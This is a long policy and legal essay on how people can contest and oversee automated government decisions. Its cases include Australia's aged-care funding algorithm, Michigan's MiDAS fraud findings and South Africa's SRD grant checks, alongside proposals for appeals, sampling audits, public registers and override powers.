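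The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and confirmed that assessors could not replace the system's decisions, according to EconoTimes. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, including one on plain-language explanations, routes to review and public access to algorithms. The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce results.

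The department's email and the Ombudsman's phrase conflict less than they seem to. Experts with access to fixed equations can inspect them, unlike many learned models, but a family without access cannot check anything.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or estimate how many people received a wrong one. The investigation therefore supports the complaint that officials could not correct errors, but not any particular estimate of the number of errors. The department cited its 2023 trials and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why Liao reports that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch, even though the department cites 22,002 trial assessments.

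The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation. In November, an interim report by a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The committee found that flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals or residential care too early. It also wanted a review of how much older people pay towards their services, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

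The government has made narrower changes. In June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which can progress quickly, after the tool repeatedly missed the urgency of such cases. It also created an escalation route for complex cases. Assessors can use it to change what they enter, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

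### The department's case for consistency

The department defends the restriction on grounds of equality. Funding is limited, and a fixed formula gives the same amount to people with similar needs wherever they live and whoever assesses them. Assessors still use clinical judgement when they choose the tests and record the answers.

This is a serious argument. An assessor sits in somebody's living room, often with worried relatives, and may be generous because the money is not hers. If assessors raised 5% of 200,000 results by a level, at an extra $10,000 each, it would cost $100 million a year. If the budget were fixed, that money would come from other older people. The Senate's bill would add to this pressure, because it would let assessors correct only results that are too low. The gap between asylum judges in Miami also shows how far professionals can differ when nothing constrains them.

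But the formula treats people alike only in the respects it measures. If a woman has a problem that none of the questions covers, she gets the same level as people who don't have it, which is a different kind of unequal treatment. The assessor is also the kind of reviewer the evidence supports, because she has met the person and knows things that aren't on the form.

An assessor who cannot override the algorithm can still influence the result. She can record "needs some help" as "needs a lot of help" to reach the level she thinks right, as Colorado's caseworkers did when they entered fictitious data to get round their benefits system. A bolder assessor will do this more often than a cautious one, so the inconsistency between assessors returns, but with no record of it. With an open override, the department can at least see who disagreed with the algorithm and why.

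The department could keep most of the consistency by letting assessors raise or lower a result by only one level, and only if they record a fact that the form does not capture. It could compare override rates between assessment organisations and have other assessors reassess a sample of cases without seeing the first result. If one organisation raised 20% of its results and another raised 2%, the department would know to examine their decisions. If assessors everywhere kept giving the same reason, it should probably add a question about it to the tool.

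### What the law asks of the human

Under the EU's *SCHUFA* ruling, a score that a decision-maker draws strongly on can count as an automated decision even if a person signs the result. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for information about her score. SCHUFA had supplied the score, but a bank had decided on the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision, lenders and scoring agencies could escape Article 22 of the GDPR by dividing the work between them, and neither would have to explain the score.

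The court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. An office that follows a score in 95% of cases could argue that the score is usually right. Its defence would be better if it could show what else its officials examined and how they handled the other 5%. If Australia's aged-care tool operated under EU law, its delegates could not use this defence, because they must accept the tool's result. A national law could still authorise the arrangement.

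Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. A reviewer might have all these functions and still lack permission to use them, so Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, though a court could perhaps treat time as part of the support. These duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027, and they will probably not cover fixed-rule software, however little power officials have over its results.

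English law has an older test that doesn't depend on the technology. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), a minister had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to end selective schooling. The House of Lords held that he had no adequate basis for deciding that the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

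A housing official has to decide whether there is reasonable doubt about this tenant's claim. If her screen shows only a score of 56, she can't tell that ten of those points come from the tenant's birthplace. A lawyer could use the *Tameside* duty to argue that she should have found out what went into the score before relying on it.

The Court of Appeal took a similar approach under equality law in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The police force had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer kept the training data secret. The force pointed out that officers checked every match before acting on it. The court accepted that this was an important safeguard, but held that it did not satisfy the force's duty to inquire into the software.

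The *Tameside* duty is limited, because English courts let officials decide how far to inquire and step in only if no reasonable authority would have stopped inquiring at that point. A judge might therefore accept a brief check in a routine case. The duty also gives little help where a statute leaves the official nothing to judge, as Australia's rules do for care at home. A claimant there can ask whether the assessor recorded the facts properly, but the delegate has no lawful power to decide that the formula does not suit the claimant.

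## Designing an appeal that can change the outcome

An appeal can correct only what the person hearing it has the power to change. If she has to accept a formula's result, as Australia's aged-care delegates do, she can correct the answers that went into the formula but not the formula itself. Anyone designing an appeal therefore has to decide what people may challenge.

### What a challenge can attack

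A tenant whose housing benefit has stopped might object to any of four things:

| What she attacks | Her argument | What the reviewer needs | Who else could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | "I have one employer, not two" | Power to accept new evidence | Usually nobody |
| The rule as applied | "The statute ignores compensation, but you counted mine" | Power to interpret the statute | Everyone whose compensation the program counted |
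| The rule itself | "No law lets you stop my rent money because of a score" | Power to set the rule aside | Everyone with a score |
| The use of a machine | "The law says an official must judge this" | Power to send the decision to an official | Everyone the program decided about |

Merits review suits disputes about facts or about how a rule applies, because a tribunal decides whether the decision was right and can replace it. Challenges to the rule itself or to the use of a machine usually need judicial review, in which a court decides only whether the decision was lawful. If it was not, the court often sends the case back to the agency, which may refuse the tenant again on better grounds.

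A tenant seldom knows which argument she has, only that the money has stopped and perhaps that the office's letter mentions an employer she has never heard of. One form should therefore be enough to start any of these challenges. The tribunal should also be able to refer a question about the rule to a court. Otherwise the office can correct her record, restore her payments and avoid a ruling on the cut-off.

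### What European law leaves open

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives a person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. It applies directly only when the automated decision rests on a contract or on her explicit consent. Where a national law authorises the decision, as it usually does for a benefits agency, that law must include "suitable measures" to protect her, but the article does not list them. Many European countries already let people appeal benefit decisions under ordinary administrative law, so claimants there may have better rights than the GDPR gives them.

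Even where Article 22(3) applies, it does not specify who hears the challenge, how long they may take, whether they must consider new evidence, or what happens to her money in the meantime. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the right to contest is central to Article 22 but "barely articulated" there. They argue that the right to express a point of view should let people submit facts that the model never used, which is a plausible reading, though it is not stated in the text. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, these rights serve the individual whose data is at issue, so public scrutiny of a whole system will often depend on litigation.

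### Four models of contestation

The phrase "barely articulated" comes from Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, who want the United States to adopt an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on constitutional due process. They sort systems for contesting decisions along two axes. A system can lay down detailed rules or broad standards, and it can guarantee only a procedure or also a substantive right, meaning a right to a particular kind of result. For the housing office, the four combinations might look like this:

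| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Broad standard | The office must give tenants a fair chance to object | The office must also lift any unreasonable suspension |
| Detailed rule | An official new to the case must answer within 14 days | If the office cannot prove its reason by day 14, it must resume payment |

A broad procedural standard, roughly what Article 22(3) provides, can cover lenders, schools and welfare offices without a separate law for each. It also lets the agency decide what is fair until someone challenges it in court. Detailed procedural rules are easier to enforce, because a tenant doesn't need a lawyer to tell whether an office missed a 14-day deadline. However, the office can meet its deadlines and still reject every objection.

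A broad substantive right helps people whose problem nobody foresaw, such as a claimant who missed a deadline because she was in a coma. It also produces less predictable results, because reviewers will disagree about what is reasonable. A detailed rule with a substantive right gives a tenant the most protection in common disputes. American credit card law is similar. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must resolve the dispute within 90 days and may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Such rules suit disputes that recur thousands of times in the same form, as many benefit disputes do. A sensible system would use them for missing payslips and employers' mistakes, and keep a broad right for everything else.

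### Whether payment should continue

American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how far a further safeguard would reduce the risk;
3. the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

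George Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing before his disability benefits were stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court had required a hearing before welfare payments were stopped, because people on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited. It ruled against Eldridge because disability benefits did not depend on being poor, the decision to end them rested largely on doctors' written reports, and he would get back pay if he won. The Court acknowledged that he could wait more than a year for a decision on his appeal. Congress later let people on disability benefits ask for payments to continue while they appealed, which is more than the Constitution requires.

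Stopping a housing benefit is closer to *Goldberg*. The benefit goes only to people on low incomes, and back pay does not return a home the tenant has already lost. The risk of error is also high, since 380 of the 500 tenants above the office's low cut-off were honest. A telephone call before each suspension would prevent many of these mistakes cheaply.

The best argument for stopping payment during an appeal is that it saves the government money. Suppose 100 tenants appeal, each appeal takes 12 weeks, the benefit is $200 a week, and 40 of them win. If payment continues, the 60 who lose receive $144,000 they were not owed. If the office recovers half of that, it loses $72,000. If payment stops, the 40 tenants who were owed the benefit each go without a total of $2,400 during the 12 weeks.

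Whether to continue payment during an appeal depends on how much going without a dollar for a time harms an eligible tenant, compared with how much losing one for good harms the office. If *q* is the share of appeals that succeed and *r* is the share of overpaid money the office recovers, payment should continue when the harm to the tenant is more than (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)/*q* times the harm to the office. Here that threshold is 0.75, which the ratio of harms easily exceeds for a tenant facing eviction. If only 10% of appeals succeeded, the threshold would be 4.5, and the decision would be much closer.

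Continued payment gives people a reason to appeal even when they expect to lose. The office can limit this by requiring them to appeal promptly and by deciding quickly. If it decided in four weeks instead of 12, its loss would fall to $24,000. Continued payment also gives the office a reason to decide quickly, because delay costs it money instead of saving it money, as it does when payment stops. First-time applicants are harder to accommodate, since paying them during an appeal would give three months' benefit to anyone who applied and then appealed. An emergency payment and a fast hearing would suit them better.

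The *Mathews* test has a weakness when software makes the decisions, because courts apply it to cases as a whole. A program that is right 95% of the time may look safe even if all its mistakes affect people who are paid weekly. An agency applying the test should estimate the risk of error separately for each group it can identify.

### Why explanations do not suffice

A tenant who learns that her risk score was 0.73 knows why the office suspended her, but she can't check the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) uses a similar score to argue that opacity is one of five ways contestation fails, and the only one that most reforms address.

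Freiesleben and colleagues make the argument more precisely. Suppose the office tells a tenant that it would have kept paying her if she had moved house once instead of twice. She thinks it is absurd to treat two nearly identical tenants so differently. She may be right, but the mistake could be in how the office would treat the tenant who moved once, and perhaps it should suspend payments to both. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other common kinds of explanation. Even when people are right about how a model should behave, a conflict with the explanation shows only that the model errs somewhere near their case. Most models err somewhere, so this is a poor reason to reverse a particular decision.

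They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an agency to reverse a decision by its own standards. The simplest is proof that a fact is wrong. If the tenant proves that the second employer actually employs someone else with the same name, and the model would have cleared her with only one employer, the office can uphold the suspension only by doubting its own model. To find such errors, she needs to see the data the office used and be able to rerun the model with corrected facts.

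A person appealing a decision may also have evidence that the model could not use. A student accused of cheating can produce early drafts of the essay, and a tenant might have a letter showing that a large deposit was back pay. Ignoring relevant evidence can only make decisions less accurate on average, if the office interprets it correctly and collecting it costs little. But the model was never trained on such letters, so a person usually has to judge how much they matter.

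The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give different answers about the same person. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as which random numbers to start from, and each choice produces a slightly different model. Two models that each judge 900 of 1,000 tenants correctly can disagree about as many as 200 of them if they misjudge different people.

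Suppose the vendor trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 would suspend the tenant and 30 would not. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues use the smaller share, here 30%, as a lower bound on the chance that one of these models misjudges her, unless the office has good reason to think its own model is better than the others. They want agencies to tell people how much the models disagreed.

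The models' disagreement shows that chance played a part in her suspension, but not which models are right. If the office cleared everyone the models disagreed about, it would also clear some people who had cheated. Sending those cases to an official with time to investigate would be more sensible. Agreement also proves little, since all 100 models learned from the same past investigations and may reproduce the investigators' prejudices.

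This approach helps people challenge wrong facts and misapplied rules. By design, it takes the agency's standards as given, so it does not help a tenant who thinks the cut-off itself is too harsh. It also works best when the agency wants to reach the right answer. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict, as they may when each successful appeal costs the agency money.

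### Michigan's fraud findings

People can't use even a well-designed appeal if they don't know about the decision. Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' records with employers' reports, and when they differed, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without an official reading the file. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks when the person had not worked. The agency demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

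Claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire and 30 days to appeal against a finding. But the agency often sent the questionnaire to an online account that people had stopped checking when they found work, and posted letters to addresses they had left. Many first heard of the accusation when the state took their money, after the deadline for an appeal had passed.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and, under pressure from a federal lawsuit, reviewed the old ones. It found that 93% of a first batch of 22,427 were wrong. In the full review, 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, and even among another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. That rate may be lower because staff prevented some mistakes or because they handled clearer cases.

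The review started from the agency's list of findings rather than waiting for complaints, so it helped people whom the appeal process had missed, though it came years too late for many of them. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages for denying them due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A simpler precaution would have been to start the time limit for appeals only when the agency could show that the person had received the notice, and to try another address when a message went unanswered.

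### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, many people knew that the state had refused them a grant, and very large numbers appealed. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced during the pandemic, pays R370 (about US$23) a month to some 8 million adults with almost no income. The social security agency accepts applications only online. Every month it checks applicants against government databases and looks for deposits in their bank accounts.

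The number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new regulations took effect in April 2022. The regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, though it later rose to R624. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital application process, but the lower limit means that can't be the whole explanation.

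A refused applicant could appeal online within 90 days, but Regulation 6(c) barred any evidence she had not supplied when she applied. The application form let her upload only what it asked for. If the bank check counted money her brother had sent for their mother's medicine, she had no way to prove what the money was for.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that both automated checks breached the rights of people entitled to the grant (Twala, 2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because the student aid and unemployment insurance schemes keep people on their records after they have left. The judge called it "absurd" to make applicants keep the government's own databases up to date. The bank check treated every deposit as income, even a one-off gift or money the applicant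 was holding for somebody else. Twala found that the state kept using the checks to save money by reducing the number of recipients.

The state had conceded during the case that the appeal was too narrow. Twala struck the word "not" from Regulation 6(c), so that an applicant "may" submit new evidence. The government had argued that a wider appeal would correct wrong refusals. Twala replied that waiting for an appeal would harm people who needed the grant to eat. Twala also ordered the agency to accept applications in person.

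The court struck out both checks because of bad data and a crude definition of income, so its ruling does not forbid automated vetting in general. But the order is still sweeping, because it leaves the agency with only applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire. The state has a fair point that a scheme this large needs some protection against fraud.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants' lawyer told the judges that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail, which he called a "massive red flag". The state's lawyer said that a refused applicant learns the reason and can then correct the relevant database, and that the appeal tribunal checks the information from the databases.

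A 99% failure rate on appeal is little evidence that the refusals were right if the tribunal consults the same outdated records, because it will then confirm nearly every refusal, right or wrong. The applicants' lawyer also cited estimates that database errors wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants.

Damons (2026) reports in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* that the state warned of "administrative paralysis" if human intervention replaced the automated process. This is plausible for first decisions. If an official spent 15 minutes a month on each of the 15 million people in the system, the agency would need about 25,000 officials working 150 hours a month. Giving the same time to a million appeals would take about 1,700 officials. At an assumed R30,000 a month each, they would cost R50 million a month, less than 2% of the roughly R3 billion that the grant pays out monthly. Paying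 grants to people whose appeals succeeded would cost more than the officials.

The court had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The department responsible for the grant says it cannot finalise the policy meant to replace the grant until the court rules.

### People who never appeal

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 5,000 people in a year. If 10% of them appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 300 refusals and 4,700 stand. A tribunal that never made a mistake would correct only 500. Persuading 20% of them to appeal would correct 600, even if the tribunal didn't improve.

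An agency's record can yield very different reversal rates, depending on which decisions are counted. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the two sides cited rates ranging from 58.6% of certain appealed decisions to 3.3% overall. A high success rate among appeals, such as the 59% of decided aged-care reviews in Australia that led to a change, does not show how many people were wrongly refused and never asked for a review.

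A successful appeal can help those people if the agency looks for others in the same position. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 wrong refusals come from one fault in how the program counts weekly pay, and the rest come from unrelated errors. At the same rates, 180 of the successful appeals would involve weekly pay and 120 would involve other errors. If the first weekly pay appeal led the agency to repair the fault and rerun its old cases, all 3,000 of those refusals would be corrected, along with the 120 others. The number of uncorrected wrong refusals would fall from 4,700 to 1,880.

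Agencies do not always want to check whether an error found in one appeal affects other people. From 2017, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that Centrelink could not base a Robodebt demand on averaged income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the department that ran Centrelink did not appeal to the higher level, where a ruling would have been public. The department complied with the rulings in those cases but went on averaging other people's income for more than two years.

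The law should therefore require an agency that loses an appeal to say whether the same fault could affect others and, if so, to correct their cases without waiting for them to ask. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) similarly calls for an impartial second look, with published timelines and remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that finding systemic errors through individual challenges can also save the government money in the long run.

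Reopening old cases has drawbacks. People who have spent money in good faith need to know that a decision is final, and an agency that reruns thousands of files will find that it overpaid some claimants. It could reopen cases only in the claimant's favour, unless it has evidence of fraud. A legislature might also limit how far back the agency must look, though a short limit would reward agencies that hide their mistakes until the limit has passed.

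Publishing the outcomes of appeals would make faults harder to hide. For each program, the agency could report how many people it refused, how many appealed, how long they waited, and how many won, lost, withdrew or settled, with the reason for each reversal. Settlements matter because an agency can avoid an unfavorable ruling by paying the person who is about to win. Tribunals should also publish their reasoning with names removed, so that a welfare lawyer who sees the same argument succeed repeatedly can challenge the rule on behalf of everyone it affects, including people who never appealed.

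### AI for and against the claimant

A language model can now read a refusal letter, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal within minutes. This is most useful to people who write poorly or can't afford a lawyer, and it could greatly increase the proportion of people who appeal, currently 10%. It also means that hopeless appeals take almost no effort. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have "drastically increased" the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

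More appeals can even mean fewer corrections. Suppose the agency also refuses 20,000 people correctly, and the tribunal can hear 1,000 cases a year and takes them in random order:

| | Before writing tools | After |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by wrongly refused people | 500 (10%) | 1,500 (30%) |
| Appeals by rightly refused people | 400 (2%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| Appeals heard in the year | 900 | 1,000 |
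| Wrong refusals corrected | 300 | About 257 |

The tribunal would correct 900 wrong refusals if it had enough staff to hear all 3,500 appeals. With too few staff, it corrects fewer than before, and 2,500 people are still waiting at the end of the year.

Tribunals could not reliably detect machine-written appeals, and banning them would mostly hurt people who have no other help. Making long documents unnecessary would be better. A form could show the claimant the facts the agency relied on, ask which are wrong and let her attach evidence. She would not need to cite any cases, so a language model would have less opportunity to invent them. The agency could then correct obvious errors within days and leave genuine disputes to the tribunal.

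Tribunals could also use AI to decide appeals. Rerunning the program that refused the claimant would achieve nothing, but a separate system that read her new evidence might do better, and would answer in minutes instead of months. That speed matters a lot to someone who can't pay her rent. However, two systems can share a mistake if they come from the same vendor or were trained on the same past decisions. Where Article 22(3) applies, the claimant also has a right to human intervention.

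One workable arrangement would let a machine grant an appeal but never reject one. If the new payslip shows that the tenant qualifies, the office resumes payment that day. Every other appeal goes to a person who had no part in the original decision. People might send forged payslips, so the office should check a random sample with employers. It should also have officials review some of the granted appeals without seeing the machine's decision, because tenants are unlikely to report errors that benefit them.

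## Checking the whole system in public

A tribunal can restore one tenant's payments without learning that the program suspends immigrants twice as often as other people. The tenant can't point this out, because her letter describes only her own case. Appeals also seldom reveal wrongly approved claims, and many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. So somebody has to examine the system as a whole, starting before it makes its first decision.

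### Assessment before launch

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. The agency must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national regulator of the results. The regulator does not have to approve them, so an agency that reports a serious risk can still launch the system. The duty should start in December 2027, along with most of the other rules for the Act's listed uses.

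Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets a stricter procedure. A department fills in a questionnaire and publishes the result. The answers produce a risk score that places the system on one of four levels. A program may decide without direct human involvement on the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision on the upper two. The directive also covers software that follows fixed rules, so it would apply to a system like Robodebt, which Article 27 probably would not cover.

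A weakness of the Canadian procedure is that the department scores its own system. If the system earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. A system that scored 55% would drop from the third level to the second, and the directive would no longer require a person to make the decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but before launch the department can only promise that they will.

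Even a careful assessment can be wrong. Amsterdam tested Smart Check thoroughly, and the model looked fair until the city used it on live applications. An assessment can stop a system that has no legal basis or relies on a forbidden feature, but it cannot show how the system will perform.

### A public register

People can ask questions about a system only if they know it exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in 2022. In the UK Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones introduced the *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, which would require public authorities to assess their automated decision systems and adopt transparency standards for them.

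What the public can learn from the American inventory depends on its rules for inclusion. OMB tells agencies to report a use when they are unsure, but they have to list a retired system in only one more inventory. Someone who learns of a debt three years after the system was retired might not find it in the latest edition. The inventory also leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, as many benefits systems do.

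A more useful register would keep old entries and cover every program that makes or largely determines decisions about people. For each program, it could list the legal provision, the responsible official, the vendor, the number of people refused, the date of the last change and the latest measured error rate. A journalist or welfare lawyer could then see which systems deserved attention. The error rate would be the hardest entry to fill in, because the agency would have to check its past decisions.

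### Sampling live decisions

Suppose an agency makes a million automated decisions a year. An auditor picks 1,000 at random, has experienced officials decide them again without seeing the program's result, and finds 50 errors, or 5%. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0135,

or about 1.4 percentage points. The true error rate is therefore probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. The margin would be about the same for ten million decisions, because it depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the programme. If two officials each spent half an hour on every case, the check would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months of one person's work.

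The total can hide a much worse result for the people the program refuses:

| | Decisions in the sample | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Refusals | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All decisions | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The agency could truthfully report that 95% of its decisions were right even though one in five refusals was wrong. The estimate for refusals is also much less precise, with a margin of error of nearly 8 points, because the sample contains only 100 refusals.

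Small groups are even harder to check. If foster carers make 1% of the claims, the sample will contain about ten of theirs. If five of those ten decisions are wrong, the true error rate for foster carers could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. An auditor who looked only at the total would not notice the problem, because foster carers account for only five of the 50 errors. Sampling another 400 claims from foster carers would reduce the margin of error to about 5 points, but the auditor would have to suspect a problem with that group first. Auditors can use complaints, appeals and information from welfare groups to help decide where to look.

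A sample can also miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 1,000 will contain no case of it, even though the fault would harm 1,000 people a year. Caputo suggests that a separate AI system could eventually audit every decision, since running another copy costs little. That would help catch rare faults, provided people kept checking a random sample to see whether the auditing system shared the first system's mistakes.

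### Auditors and their access

An agency that draws its own sample can choose a good month or exclude difficult cases, and it has a reason to count a doubtful refusal as correct. External auditors have less reason to be lenient. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The other six had faults such as weak control over performance, possible bias and poor security.

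Such an audit requires records and people willing to answer questions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, spent 18 months examining how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, handled data. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026), four agencies gave the GAO incomplete information and two did not engage with it. The GAO could not be sure whether they had protected the public's data. Its audit did not concern automated decisions, but auditors examining those decisions would face the same obstacle. The law therefore needs to give auditors the right to inspect code, data and staff emails, and vendor contracts need to give them the same access.

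### Legislatures, courts and the power to suspend

Auditors can usually only report what they find. A legislature can change the statute, withhold money or question the minister in public, but its members have little time to read technical reports. Caputo proposes giving congressional staff an AI tool that answers questions about an agency's records, such as which assumptions a cost estimate depends on. Caputo admits that the tool would not help legislators who don't want to know. An annual hearing on the programs with the highest measured error rates would be cheaper and could start immediately.

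Courts can order an agency to stop, as The Hague District Court in effect did with SyRI, but only after somebody sues. They must also decide what happens to past decisions. Cancelling a million decisions because of a flaw that affected some of them could leave people who were rightly paid unsure of their entitlement. Caputo therefore suggests that courts should often leave the decisions in place while the agency corrects the flaw, though they may need to cancel them if the system has systematically refused eligible people. Where a vendor claims trade secrecy, a court can let the challenger's experts see the material in confidence.

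A lawsuit can take years, so somebody also needs the power to suspend a system quickly. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, designs such a power for traffic lights, power grids and heating in public buildings:

| Who can act | Reason | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | Immediate danger | 4 hours |
| City official | A measure of fairness, access or service quality crosses a limit | 72 hours |
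| Standing board with community members | Serious, lasting or systemic harm | 30 days |

Each pause switches the system to a fallback that the city has tested in advance. In a simulated power shortage, the original program cut power to people with medical or accessibility needs at 5.6 times the rate for other customers, relative to demand. The fallback lowered that ratio to 0.7 while cutting the same total amount of power. Mushkani's data were synthetic, and nobody has tried the design on a benefits system.

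It could still be adapted to one. The housing office's fallback would be to keep paying existing tenants while officials handled urgent new claims. The limits would need to be set before launch, for example a pause if more than 10% of sampled suspensions were wrong. Otherwise, ministers who had promised savings would have a strong incentive to dispute the limit after the figure came out. A 30-day pause may be too short to repair a program, so the board should be able to renew it.

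### Caputo's proposal

Caputo's article combines many of these checks in a new arrangement for American administrative law. It starts from what Caputo calls the "capability-accountability trap". A government that handles complicated problems needs experts and elaborate methods, but judges, legislators and voters then struggle to understand what it does. In 1887 Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways, because courts and legislatures could not set rates quickly or skilfully enough. A century later, as the Supreme Court considered how to define a source of air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

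Because overseers could not judge the substance of agencies' decisions, the law required agencies to compile records, publish reasons and respond to objections. These duties accumulated, and a recent revision of the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks government is now neither effective nor easy to understand. The Supreme Court has responded by moving power from expert agencies to judges, Congress and the president, which makes it clearer who is responsible but loses expertise.

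Caputo thinks AI could make oversight cheaper and so avoid having to choose between the two. This would take three legal changes.

Under the first, an agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would become part of the official record, so people could challenge a decision in court because the tests behind it were inadequate. For the housing office's fraud score, it would record:

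- what the score decides, whether officials review it, and how often they actually depart from it;
- where the training data came from and what is missing from it;
- error rates, overall and for separate groups;
- attempts to make the model fail, and what the office did about the weaknesses it found;
- how the office watches for changes in performance, and what would trigger a review;
- what the office can reconstruct about the reasons for a single result;
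- every change to the model, and the official who can authorise one;
- the vendor's terms, including the right to audit.

A program that sorted the office's post would need much less.

Another reform would require new procedure when an agency materially alters a model. An update would count as material if it substantially changed how many people qualify, which facts drive the result, how different groups fare or how the model is built. The agency would then update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. Suppose the vendor retrains the fraud model, and it still suspends 500 tenants but now relies on bank deposits instead of changes of address. Tenants would need different evidence to defend themselves. Caputo compares such an update to amending a rule, and would scale the procedure to the size of the change so that agencies could still fix small faults quickly.

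Finally, judges would show "deference to audit". They would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a proper dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had independent auditors confirm this. A challenger could still win by identifying a particular flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed, but not by arguing only that nobody should trust AI. Agencies that skipped the audits would face more sceptical judges. Caputo wants audit units inside agencies, outside checks by the GAO and inspectors general, and a central office to review the systems with the greatest effects.

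### Whether audits become paperwork

Caputo complains that procedure has made government slow but proposes more of it, as the article acknowledges. An agency could compile a dossier of impressive test results that nobody reads and use it to win in court. A tenant would be worse off than before if judges presumed that the fraud score was sound because its paperwork was complete.

Caputo's main answer is that oversight might take less work per decision as the system grows, because checking a result usually takes less work than producing it and an agency can reuse one audit for many decisions. If an audit takes 2,000 hours and the program makes a million decisions a year, the audit takes about 7 seconds per decision. If the vendor changed the model materially every month and each change needed a full audit, the figure would be 86 seconds. The time per decision therefore depends heavily on how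 often models change and how much of an old audit remains valid. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if the cost of auditing grows in proportion to the complexity of the models.

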